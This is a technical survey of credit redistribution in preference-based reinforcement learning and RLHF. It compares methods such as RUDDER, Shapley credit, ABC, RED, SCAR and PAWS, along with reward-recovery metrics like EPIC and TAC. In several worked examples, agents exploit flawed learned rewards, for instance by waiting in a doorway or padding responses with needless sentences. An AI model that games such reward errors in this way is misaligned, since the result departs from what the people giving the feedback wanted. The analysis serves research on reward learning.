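Suppose one such label prefers a segment with eight steps in the corridor, one in the doorway and one at the goal to a segment with ten steps of waiting in the doorway. Under the position-based reward, their predicted returns are 1 and 7, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.25%. The doorway occurs ten times in the rejected segment and once in the preferred one, while the goal occurs once, in the preferred segment. If the reward is a table with an entry for each position, training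 on this label therefore lowers the doorway's reward nine times as fast as it raises the goal's.

| | Each corridor position | Doorway | Goal | Preferred segment | Rejected segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 7 |
| Once the preferred segment leads by 2 | 0.09 | −0.1 | 0.39 | 1 | −1 |

The agent no longer gains by waiting in the doorway, but the eight corridor positions now have reward that they shouldn't have. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that stays in the corridor would collect about 1.8, compared with 1 for walking to the goal. The next round of clips would have to correct that too, since online learning fixes mistakes in the reward one at a time, as the agent exploits them.

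The repair also depends on which clips the person sees. If both clips show ten steps of waiting, the predicted returns are equal, the person calls it a tie, and the gradient is zero. The person has to compare waiting with something else. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed most, and found that this made performance worse in some tasks. If all the models use the same redistribution rule, they may all assign waiting a similarly high value, and the method would then be unlikely to select pairs that test it. Once the label budget runs out, any remaining mistakes stay in the reward.

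With a fixed dataset, the labeller never sees the agent's new behaviour. Whether this matters depends on the data. Many algorithms for fixed datasets, including IQL, keep the policy close to actions that occur in the data, so an agent is unlikely to wait in the doorway if nobody in the dataset did. The danger is greater when waiting occurs in the unlabelled data but not in the labelled segments. The reward model then gives every unlabelled step of waiting a reward of 0.7, and the algorithm has real examples of waiting to learn from. This can easily happen when a few hundred labelled segments come from a much larger dataset. To check for it, someone could find the unlabelled segments with the highest predicted returns and ask a person to compare them with ordinary successes.

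### Credit that depends on the current policy

Even a redistribution proven to preserve the best policy may do so only while the method keeps updating it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* redistributes known returns based on how an episode would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. A simulator replays the episode, replacing some actions with ones from a baseline policy. It keeps the original chance events wherever the replay matches the original episode.

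Let $Y$ be the original return and $Y^Z$ the return after replacing the set of actions $Z$. The contribution of that set is $f(Z) = Y - Y^Z$. The credit for the action at timestep $t$ is its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z\cup\{t\}) - f(Z)\big].$$

The credit $\phi_t$ is the average change in return from replacing action $t$, taken over all orders of replacing the $T$ actions one at a time. The credits in an episode add up to $Y - Y^{\text{all}}$, where $Y^{\text{all}}$ is the return after replacing every action. To get a Markovian reward, the method averages $\phi_t$ over the episodes in which the current policy takes a given action in a given state.

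In a noisy 100-step task where only the first action mattered, the method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each one required an extra simulated episode, so it used about half as much simulation overall.

The credits depend strongly on the baseline. In a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the researchers divided the credit for the same successful episode using two baselines. With a baseline that acted randomly, all 13 steps received similar credit, though the steps after the door received somewhat less. With a baseline that could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door received almost none.

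The redistributed reward has the same best policies as the original if the baseline policy stays fixed, because the average of $Y^{\text{all}}$ is then a constant and maximising total credit also maximises the return. During training, the method instead uses the current policy as its own baseline. $Y$ and $Y^{\text{all}}$ then have the same average under every policy, so the expected total credit is always zero and can't be used to rank policies. The paper states that the best policies are the same, but its proof treats the average of $Y^{\text{all}}$ as unaffected by the policy, which is not true in this case. The credits for single actions still show how to improve the current policy, but they do not form one fixed reward that is valid for all policies.

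Freezing them can therefore change the best policy. Suppose the agent first chooses between taking a coin worth 0.7, which ends the task, and entering the doorway. From the doorway, it can step to the goal for a reward of 1 or give up for 0. The current policy enters the doorway 10% of the time and, once there, steps to the goal 10% of the time. The table shows the average credits under this policy and after the agent has learned to always step from the doorway to the goal.

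| Action | Credit under the original policy | Credit after learning to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Enter the doorway | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| Step to the goal | 0.495 | 0 |
| Give up | −0.055 | never occurs |

If the original credits stay frozen, entering the doorway and stepping to the goal earns $-0.54 + 0.495 = -0.045$, while taking the coin earns 0.06, even though the goal is worth more. If the method recalculates the credits, the agent learns to step to the goal from the doorway, and entering the doorway then becomes the better first choice.

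The error arises because the credits scale down advantages by different amounts in different states. When the policy is its own baseline, an action's average credit is its advantage (its Q-value minus the policy's average return from that state) multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller for states that the replays seldom reach. The advantages themselves, frozen and used as rewards, would be harmless, because they equal the true reward plus potential shaping, averaged over the next states, with the policy's expected return as the potential. In the example, the factor is 1 for the first choice but only 0.55 in the doorway, so the step to the goal gets too little credit to make up for the penalty for entering.

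*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* avoids this problem by recalculating the credits of stored episodes under the current policy. This requires a simulator and known rewards. A reward model trained on a fixed set of preference labels is normally frozen before policy training starts. If its credits describe the policy that collected the data, as HPL's averaged rewards do, they become outdated as the new policy improves.

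## Spreading a response-level score over the tokens of a language model

RUDDER requires known returns. Chatbot developers can instead use scores from a reward model, which they train on preferences and then apply to every response the language model writes. The score may be wrong, but it is a number they can divide among the response's tokens.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one response. People compare two finished responses to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry model to give the preferred one a higher score. The reward model is usually a transformer that reads the prompt $x$ and the finished response $y$ and outputs one score $r(x,y)$ for the whole response, rather than a sum of token rewards. As with robot segments, the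 label does not show which tokens led to the preference.

Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model on its scores, typically with PPO. The last token receives the whole score and all earlier tokens receive 0. Each token also receives a small KL penalty if the model strays from its original behaviour. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the final score from the text so far. When the actual score differs from the estimate, PPO passes the error back through the earlier tokens. The error shrinks at each token, as with eligibility traces, so little of it directly reaches the start of a long response.

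Hindsight PRIOR and SPW divide credit while the reward model is being trained, so they can distort the learned reward. Here the reward model is already fixed, and splitting its score over the tokens changes only the timing of the reward.

### Three ways to split a score

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed Attention Based Credit (ABC). When the reward model computes its score at the end of the response, its last layer gives each earlier token an attention weight. ABC averages these weights over the attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. Token $t$, with weight $\alpha_t$, then receives

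$$R_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y).$$

The reward model already computes the attention weights, so using them to split the score adds almost no computation. However, the reward model and the language model must divide text into the same tokens.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply RUDDER's rule to the reward model's own score. Each token receives the change in the score from adding that token to the text:

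$$R_t = r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$. The reward model already builds an internal representation at every token when it reads a response. RED applies the final scoring layer to all of them instead of only the last, so it also adds little computation and needs no further training.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values, which *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* applies to actions. They divide the response into $N$ spans, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the spans in the set $S$ remain and blanks replace the others. Span $i$ receives the average of

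$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$$

over all orders of adding the spans, where $S$ is the set of spans added before it. The language model collects this reward at the last token of the span.

SCAR takes much more computation. The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of spans, which is about a million scores for 20 spans. Cao and colleagues use an approximation, the Owen value, that adds or removes related spans as blocks, so the number of scores grows only with the square of $N$. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a summarisation task took 48 GPU-hours when the spans were single tokens and 7 when they were phrases.

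For example, suppose a reward model for favourable film reviews gives a score of 2 to "Slow start, but never boring." It gives these scores to parts of the sentence, and 0 to an empty response:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Slow start, | −1 |
| but never | 0 |
| boring. | −3 |
| Slow start, but never | −1 |
| Slow start, boring. | −4 |
| but never boring. | 3 |

If we treat each of the three spans as a single token and assume attention weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the methods divide the score as follows.

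| Method | Slow start, | but never | boring. | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ABC | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| RED | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| SCAR | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

ABC gives the complaint about the slow start a small positive reward, because attention weights are never negative. RED and SCAR both penalise it but differ on the rest. Under RED, "boring." gets 3 because the score rises from −1 to 2 when it appears. Under SCAR, "but never" gets 3, the average of the 6 it adds when "boring." is present and the 0 it adds when "boring." is absent. SCAR gives "boring." 0, because it lowers the score by 3 without "but never" and raises it by 3 with "but never".

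Cao and colleagues give a real example in which a review described scenes as "disturbing to sit through" but ended by praising a "powerful and moving story". SCAR gave negative credit to the words in the first phrase and the largest reward to "moving". ABC put most of the reward near the end and gave a considerable share to the final full stop.

### Why the best policy stays the same

All three papers use potential shaping to prove that their split leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The conclusion is correct in each case, but only RED's split is potential shaping in the standard sense.

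Chan and colleagues define the potential of a text as the final score multiplied by the attention weights accumulated so far. In the example, the potential after "Slow start," is $0.1\times 2 = 0.2$. If the review had instead continued "but never funny." and scored −2 with the same weights, the potential at that point would have been −0.2. This potential therefore depends on text that has not yet been generated, whereas a standard potential has one value per state.

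It also ends at the full score instead of zero. Adding such shaping to the original reward doubles the total, and this is what the paper's first formula does. Doubling every score does not change which response scores highest, but it halves the relative weight of the KL penalty, so the best compromise between the two can change. Chan and colleagues avoid this with a second formula:

$$R_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,r(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T],$$

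where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the score ABC redistributes.

These rewards always add up to $r(x,y)$, so without discounting, every response keeps its original return, and the best policies stay the same by the argument behind RUDDER's Theorem 1. Chan and colleagues warn that their proposition would not hold at $\beta = 1$, where no reward remains in its original place, but the argument from equal totals applies there too.

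Cao and colleagues' proof also mentions potential shaping, but it relies on the token rewards adding up to the full score, as Shapley values do by construction. Like ABC's shares, Shapley values depend on the finished response, which adds noise to the credit for early tokens but does not change the best policy.

RED's rewards are exactly the original reward shaped with a potential, including at the last token. The potential is the reward model's score while the response is unfinished and 0 once it is finished. The rewards add up to $r(x,y)$ minus the score of the prompt alone. Subtracting the prompt's score is harmless because it is the same for every response to that prompt.

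Li and colleagues also prove that potential shaping leaves every token's advantage unchanged when the value estimates are exact. PPO's updates depend on those advantages, so RED would make no difference with a perfect critic. Any benefit must therefore come from making the task easier for an imperfect critic. Two results fit this explanation. Chan and colleagues found that ABC greatly reduced the critic's error in a dialogue task. Li and colleagues found that RED helped less with RLOO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a critic.

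### What a score for unfinished text means

RUDDER trains its network to predict the final return at every timestep. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its scores for finished responses, so its scores at earlier tokens need not predict the final score. RED still treats these earlier scores as measures of progress.

In the example, suppose reviews for this prompt score 0 on average, those that begin "Slow start," score −0.5, and those that continue "but never" score 1.8. A forecast would then give the three spans rewards of −0.5, 2.3 and 0.2. Most of the credit goes to "but never" because it makes a favourable ending likely. The reward model instead scores "Slow start, but never" as if the review ended there, so RED delays the credit until "boring." The delay could be much longer in a long argument whose point comes in the last sentence. A full stop might also get a large reward just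 because it makes the text look finished.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) objects that partial text lies outside the reward model's training distribution, so methods that score it get inaccurate rewards. Zhang, a co-author of SCAR, presents Shapley values as the solution. But SCAR scores text with blanks in the middle, which is at least as unusual as text that stops early. Cao and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. This assumption fails, for example, when the reward comes from a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem.

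Bad scores for unfinished text can slow learning, as false rewards did in RUDDER's Atari experiments. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the rewards and correcting the total at the last token. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, RED did better than PPO with the whole score given at the end. However, random noise averages out over many responses, and the errors of a reward model that consistently misjudges a certain kind of unfinished sentence would not.

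They also asked 20 people to look at ten responses each and judge whether RED's rewards highlighted the most important words. The participants judged 97% of the examples reasonable. They did not rate the rewards of any other method, so the result does not show that RED finds important words better than attention does.

### Results on reviews, summaries and dialogue

The table shows reward-model scores from the three papers. The figures for ABC are averages over training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final quality. Those for RED and SCAR come from test prompts after training. The papers used different reward models or training settings, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

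| Method | Task | Language model | Whole score at the end | Uniform split | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Favourable film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| ABC | Summaries | GPT-J, 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| ABC | Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| RED | Question answering | LLaMA, 7B | 1.46 | not run | 3.48 |
| RED | Question answering | Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.16 | not run | 4.50 |
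| RED | Summaries | LLaMA, 7B | 0.22 | not run | 0.22 |
| RED | Summaries | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 | not run | 1.67 |
| SCAR | Favourable film reviews | GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR | Summaries | Pythia, 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| SCAR | Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

ABC sped up learning most clearly on film reviews, where it needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the best score of ordinary training. The reward there came from a sentiment classifier rather than from preferences. On summaries, ABC's lead was within the margin of error. In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly over the tokens achieved about 86% of ABC's gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward rather than from choosing which tokens got more of it.

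Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With longer reviews, training on a single final reward became unstable and often failed, while ABC and the uniform split stayed stable. However, they had not searched extensively for settings that might have stabilised training on a single final reward.

Cao and colleagues report that SCAR learned faster than the other methods on all three tasks. When they compared methods by computing time instead of training steps, SCAR with single tokens lagged behind ABC on summaries. SCAR with phrases reached higher scores than the other methods in the same number of GPU-hours, though this comparison used only one run per method.

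The rankings of the simpler methods vary across tests. In Chan and colleagues' tests, the uniform split did worse than a single final reward on film reviews but better in dialogue. Cao and colleagues found the reverse. The difference between training averages and final scores may explain part of this. ABC scored −0.43 in Li and colleagues' question-answering test with LLaMA, below ordinary PPO's 1.46, but 2.85 on Cao and colleagues' summaries, above the ordinary method's 1.60. Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing the earlier summarisation results and switched to another implementation. None of the three papers compares RED with SCAR.

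One of RED's experiments shows that test scores can change considerably even when the best policy stays the same. Li and colleagues restored the prompt score that RED leaves out, spreading it evenly over the tokens. On question answering, the test score fell from 3.48 to 2.77, which they take as evidence that leaving it out helps. But the scores on training prompts were almost identical, at 3.345 and 3.339, so the two versions maximised the reward about equally well.

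Other language models did most of the independent judging. An automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. For SCAR, the figures were 56% in dialogue and 61% on summaries. When GPT-4 compared RED with ordinary PPO on question answering with LLaMA, RED won 33% of the comparisons, lost 19.5% and tied the rest.

Only Li and colleagues asked people to judge the responses. For each dataset, 20 participants answered ten questions, each with three candidate responses, and could choose more than one. They chose RED's response 42% of the time on question answering and 46.5% on summaries, compared with 23.5% and 36.5% for ordinary PPO. In a third task, which balanced helpfulness against harm, they chose RED's response 56% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the same training method without RED. The preference for RED is consistent, but the study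 covers few prompts.

### Larger units and learned rewards for text

Tokens may be too small a unit for credit. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge claims and sentences, and that dividing a noisy response-level score too finely amplifies its errors. Their method first divides the score among sentences by replacing each sentence with alternatives, measuring how the score changes, and converting these changes into positive shares. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Because all shares are positive, the method, like ABC, has difficulty with responses that contain both good and bad sentences.

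Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on dialogue data and had GPT-4o-mini compare the responses. Their method beat ordinary training by about 53% to 37% and SCAR by about 48% to 43%, and the remaining comparisons were ties. With a second reward model, the lead over SCAR was only about two points. In stress tests with aggressive training settings, splitting the score by tokens alone was more prone to instability than splitting it by sentences. This supports their argument about fine splits, although no human judged the responses.

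In practice, their method multiplies PPO's advantage for each token by a weight instead of giving the token a separate reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a similar rule for training on several rewards at once, tested on writing database queries. If $q_t$ is a token's relevance to a reward and $\bar q$ is the average relevance in the response, the weight is

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}.$$

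The weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit. But the proof based on equal totals applies to rewards, not advantages. PPO can credit a token for later rewards even when its immediate reward is small, but a small weight on the token's advantage reduces that credit too. If the weight depends on what the model writes afterwards, the average update can favour the wrong token.

Another approach is to learn rewards for parts of a response directly from the preference labels. *ARCA* (2026) distinguishes such methods from RED and SCAR, which divide an existing score without training a new reward model. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, start a new text span wherever the next token is hard to predict, on the assumption that tokens within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. If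 a response has $M$ spans with rewards $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_M$, its score in the Bradley-Terry model is their average:

$$\hat R(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat r_m.$$

During PPO training, each span's reward is then split evenly among its tokens.

This brings back the ambiguity of segment labels, because training pushes up the reward of every span in a preferred response equally. As with SPW, the labels also constrain the average span reward, while the policy maximises the sum. Four spans worth 1 each have a higher average than eight worth 0.8 each, but a lower sum (4 against 6.4). Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward at each relative position in the response, which should reduce the advantage of longer responses. They report results competitive with both a single final reward and token-level rewards on three standard chatbot benchmarks.

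### A correct split of a wrong score

Keeping the best policy means keeping the policy that is best according to the reward model. The reward model that Cao and colleagues used for summaries matched people's preferences on about 74% of held-out comparisons, so it misranked roughly one pair in four. Splitting its score by any of these methods does not change those rankings.

An accurate split can make a reward model's mistake easier to learn. Suppose the reward model adds 1 point for every needless sentence. With a single reward at the end, the language model has to learn this by comparing many responses. SCAR would attach the extra point to the needless sentence. Chan and colleagues warn that better optimisation might worsen overfitting to the reward model, although they did not observe this in their experiments.

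Higher scores also did not always mean better responses. On summaries with LLaMA3, RED raised the average score from 1.88 to 1.99, but the win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 79% to 78.5%. In an example that Li and colleagues present as a success, the response from ordinary PPO said that Belgium has no king, while the RED response correctly named Leopold I as the first. But the RED response also falsely described him as the leader of the Allied forces in 1815 and divided his reign between an "Old Leopold" and a "New Leopold".

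## Tests of learning speed and of reward recovery

Credit redistribution may help an agent reach a given level of performance with fewer labels or less practice, help it perform better at the end of training, or bring its learned reward closer to the true one. Published results often merge the first two and leave out the third. Verma and Metcalf, for example, use the term "reward recovery" for a score that divides the agent's performance by a reference agent's and averages the ratio over training. An agent that stays at 66% of the reference throughout training scores 0.66, and so does one that achieves nothing for the first 34% of training and matches the reference from then on.

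### Why a good policy does not prove a good reward

Most studies judge a learned reward by training a policy on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe two ways this can mislead. The training algorithm may fail, which makes a good reward look bad. Or the reward may be wrong in a way that the test doesn't reveal. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so the reward looks right. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the state the person likes least.

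Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't show whether the two rank policies the same way. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying every reward by a large number creates a large difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Conversely, a reward close to zero everywhere differs very little from its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite order.

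### Comparing two rewards directly

A simple alternative is to correlate the learned and true rewards across individual steps. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from people with different priorities, uses Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two rewards rank the steps. It justifies this by saying that preferences determine a reward only up to order-preserving transformations. But such transformations can change which policy is best. For example, two steps worth 0.5 each are better than one worth 0.9 and one worth 0. Squaring every reward keeps the steps in the same order but changes the totals from 1 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.81, so the second pair becomes better.

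Per-step correlation also penalises redistributing reward in ways that don't change the best policy. In the corridor example, an agent takes one step along the corridor, one into the doorway and one to the goal, for true rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Potential shaping changes these to 0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the correlation between the shaped and true rewards is −0.08.

Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore potential shaping. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

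$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently from chosen distributions. If shaping subtracts a potential $\Phi(s)$ from the reward, the term $-R(s,A,S')$ adds it back, and the other terms cancel the rest. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is at most 1, and it is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor.

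Another measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), compares how two rewards rank whole episodes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

where $P$ counts the pairs of episodes on which the rankings agree, $Q$ counts those on which they disagree, and $X$ and $Y$ count the pairs tied in only one of the rankings. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

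The table shows all three measures for the corridor example. The position-based reward gives 0.7 for every step that ends in the doorway and 0.3 for reaching the goal. The EPIC calculation uses no discounting and gives equal weight to all nine combinations of current and next position. The TAC calculation uses the four kinds of behaviour from the earlier table, which include walking straight to the goal and stepping in and out of the doorway.

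| Learned reward | Correlation on the direct walk | EPIC distance | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus potential shaping | −0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Position-based reward | −0.08 | 0.74 | −0.41 |

Per-step correlation on the direct walk can't distinguish the harmless reward from the one that teaches the agent to wait in the doorway. EPIC and TAC can, but only if the data include the relevant behaviour. If every episode either went straight to the goal or never reached the doorway, the position-based reward would also have a TAC of 1.

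Gleave and colleagues showed this weakness of EPIC in a maze task. They built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's behaviour and 0.4 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. An agent trained on Mirage had an average return of −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. A reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.06 on the same mixture, and an agent trained on it had a return close to that of the agent trained on the true reward.

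They also proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The bound is loose because it contains a factor of $16/(1-\gamma)$, while returns are at most about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward. It is therefore of little use unless the distance is far below 0.06.

Later metrics take the environment into account. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. It proposes DARD, which uses the environment's actual transitions. The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, for all pairs of policies. They also treat two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they spread a reward over the possible next states. This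 suits a Markovian reward $r(s,a)$, which can include potential shaping only as an average over next states. Computing STARC requires knowing how the environment behaves, but simulated benchmarks can provide that information.

### How seldom the studies measure recovery

The main studies of uneven credit with preference labels do little to test reward recovery. Verma and Metcalf compared only policies. Gao and colleagues, in their study of importance weights, compared the overall distributions of learned and true rewards and plotted a few segments. The study of Hindsight Preference Learning compared rewards for single actions only in its gambling example.

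Other recent work shows that such measurements are practical. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports the TAC of rewards learned by PEBBLE and its extension SURF on episodes from training. PEBBLE's reward had a TAC of 0.88 on cheetah run, 0.47 on walker walk and 0.35 on humanoid stand. SURF's reward scored higher on walker walk (0.54) but lower on humanoid stand (0.16). Verma and Metcalf used both algorithms as baselines, so they could have reported the same measure for Hindsight PRIOR.

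TAC still can't replace a comparison of single steps, because many different divisions of credit give the same ranking of episodes. It also needs enough comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, TAC needed about 100 before its predictions of which trained agents would be preferred were comfortably better than chance.

### What synthetic labels can establish

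Measuring reward recovery requires a known true reward, which synthetic labellers provide. But Verma and Metcalf's labeller weights every timestep equally, so its labels can't be used to test whether a method matches human attention.

If attention shares nevertheless improve the agent, they must help in some other way. They may act as regularisation, steering the reward model away from strange rewards that happen to fit a small number of labels. They may also move reward to earlier steps, where the agent can learn from it sooner. Equal shares did little better than PEBBLE in Verma and Metcalf's test, so a general pull towards flat rewards is not enough to explain the improvement, but this result doesn't show that the attention weights identify what people care about.

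A synthetic labeller that weighted some steps more than others could test this more directly. Researchers could, for instance, make it count every grip ten times and check whether a method recovers that weighting. Verma and Metcalf varied how often their labeller made mistakes, but not how much each step counted.

Human labels, by contrast, reflect whatever weighting people really use, but the reward behind them is usually unknown. When Gao and colleagues trained on 200 human labels, they could measure how often the robot succeeded but not whether the learned reward matched what the annotators wanted.

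### Benchmarks on which wrong rewards work

A high return does not always show that the reward was useful. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets for reinforcement learning. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with a standard algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The table shows average returns over three runs.

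| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah, random data | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

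On the first four datasets, a reward with no information about the task did almost as well as the true reward, or slightly better. Shin and colleagues explain that AWR imitates the data when all rewards are zero, which works well if the data contain competent behaviour. Rewards mattered in the maze, where the recorded agent travelled to many different goals.

Some of their other results are harder to interpret. On expert Half-Cheetah data, AWR scored only 468 with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on medium-quality data. It scored 511 with a constant reward, but matching the true reward's score means less here because the policy trained with the true reward had learned so little.

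In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li et al. (2023) trained good policies on many benchmark datasets even with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They attribute this to the pessimism of algorithms for fixed datasets, which avoid behaviour that the data don't cover. If the data cover little besides good behaviour, the agent behaves well whatever the reward.

These findings weaken the evidence for Hindsight Preference Learning from the Hopper and Walker tasks, which used the same kind of data. They don't cancel it, because the methods in that study used a different training algorithm and their scores differed widely. Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL because of findings like these and used robot-arm datasets from Choi and colleagues, who had first tested each dataset with zero, random and negated rewards.

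### PAWS: imitating whole segments

The strongest recent challenge to redistribution comes from a method that does not divide credit at all. Taranovic and colleagues presented PAWS at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It trains a network to score single steps, using the ordinary preference model, but the policy never uses those scores separately. PAWS adds them up over a segment $\sigma$ to get a total $\hat S(\sigma)$ and gives the whole segment the weight

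$$w(\sigma) = \exp\big(\hat S(\sigma)/\lambda\big).$$

The policy then learns to imitate the actions in all segments, with each action weighted by its segment's $w$. A small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on a few segments. PAWS sets $\lambda$ to reach a chosen effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which equals the number of segments if all weights are equal and 1 if a single segment has all the weight. For the robot-arm tasks, Taranovic and colleagues set the effective sample size to 10% of the number of segments.

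One experiment compares PAWS with a version that weights each action by its own learned score. The table gives average success rates over ten MetaWorld tasks for each of two types of scoring network.

| Labels | Whole segments, simple network | Whole segments, transformer | Single steps, simple network | Single steps, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 52% | 40% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 78% | 67% | 63% |

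With 50 labels, using single-step scores did worse than plain imitation of the data, which reached 46%, because the harm from dividing credit unreliably outweighed the benefit of the labels.

PAWS has a smaller advantage over other methods. With 500 labels, Preference Transformer reached 74% success, and a method that trains IQL on single-step scores reached 71%. Part of the loss in the single-step version of PAWS must therefore come from how that version uses the scores. Taranovic and colleagues smoothed each method's success rates and reported the best point in training, so the figures measure peak performance instead of learning speed.

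Segment length had a large effect. When the researchers trained and updated on segments of the same length, performance with single-step scores fell sharply once segments were longer than one step. Most of the drop came by about 16 steps. PAWS was much more stable. In another test, they trained the transformer once on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and then updated the policy on shorter pieces:

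| Steps per piece in the policy update | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 78.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 64.3% |

The labels constrain only the total score over 64 steps, so errors in the scores of single steps can cancel within a full segment, but they cancel less in a shorter piece.

Taranovic and colleagues also measured how well the trained policies agreed with an expert policy about which steps in a segment contained good actions. For each of 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the steps by how likely the expert was to choose the recorded action and compared this with the trained policy's ranking. The average Spearman correlation was 0.22 for whole-segment updates and 0.05 for single-step updates. Across tasks, the whole-segment correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.57, so even the better method reproduced little of the expert's ranking on several tasks. Because both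 versions can use the same learned scores, the difference between their policies doesn't show that PAWS recovers a better reward.

Ten non-authors each labelled 50 comparisons on two tasks, and each training run used one person's labels. On opening a door, PAWS succeeded in 86% of attempts with the simple network and 82% with the transformer, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for imitation. On pressing a button, the two versions of PAWS reached 56% and 57%, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, PAWS with the simple network was still significantly better than five of the six other methods on the door task, the exception being Preference Transformer, but no lead on the button task remained significant. The test with human labels did not include the single-step version of PAWS.

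Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the main experiments also suited whole-segment updates, because action quality was fairly steady within each segment. If a robot grips a cup well and then drops it in the same segment, PAWS imitates the drop as strongly as the grip. They suggest learning weights for steps within a segment as future work, which would reintroduce redistribution.

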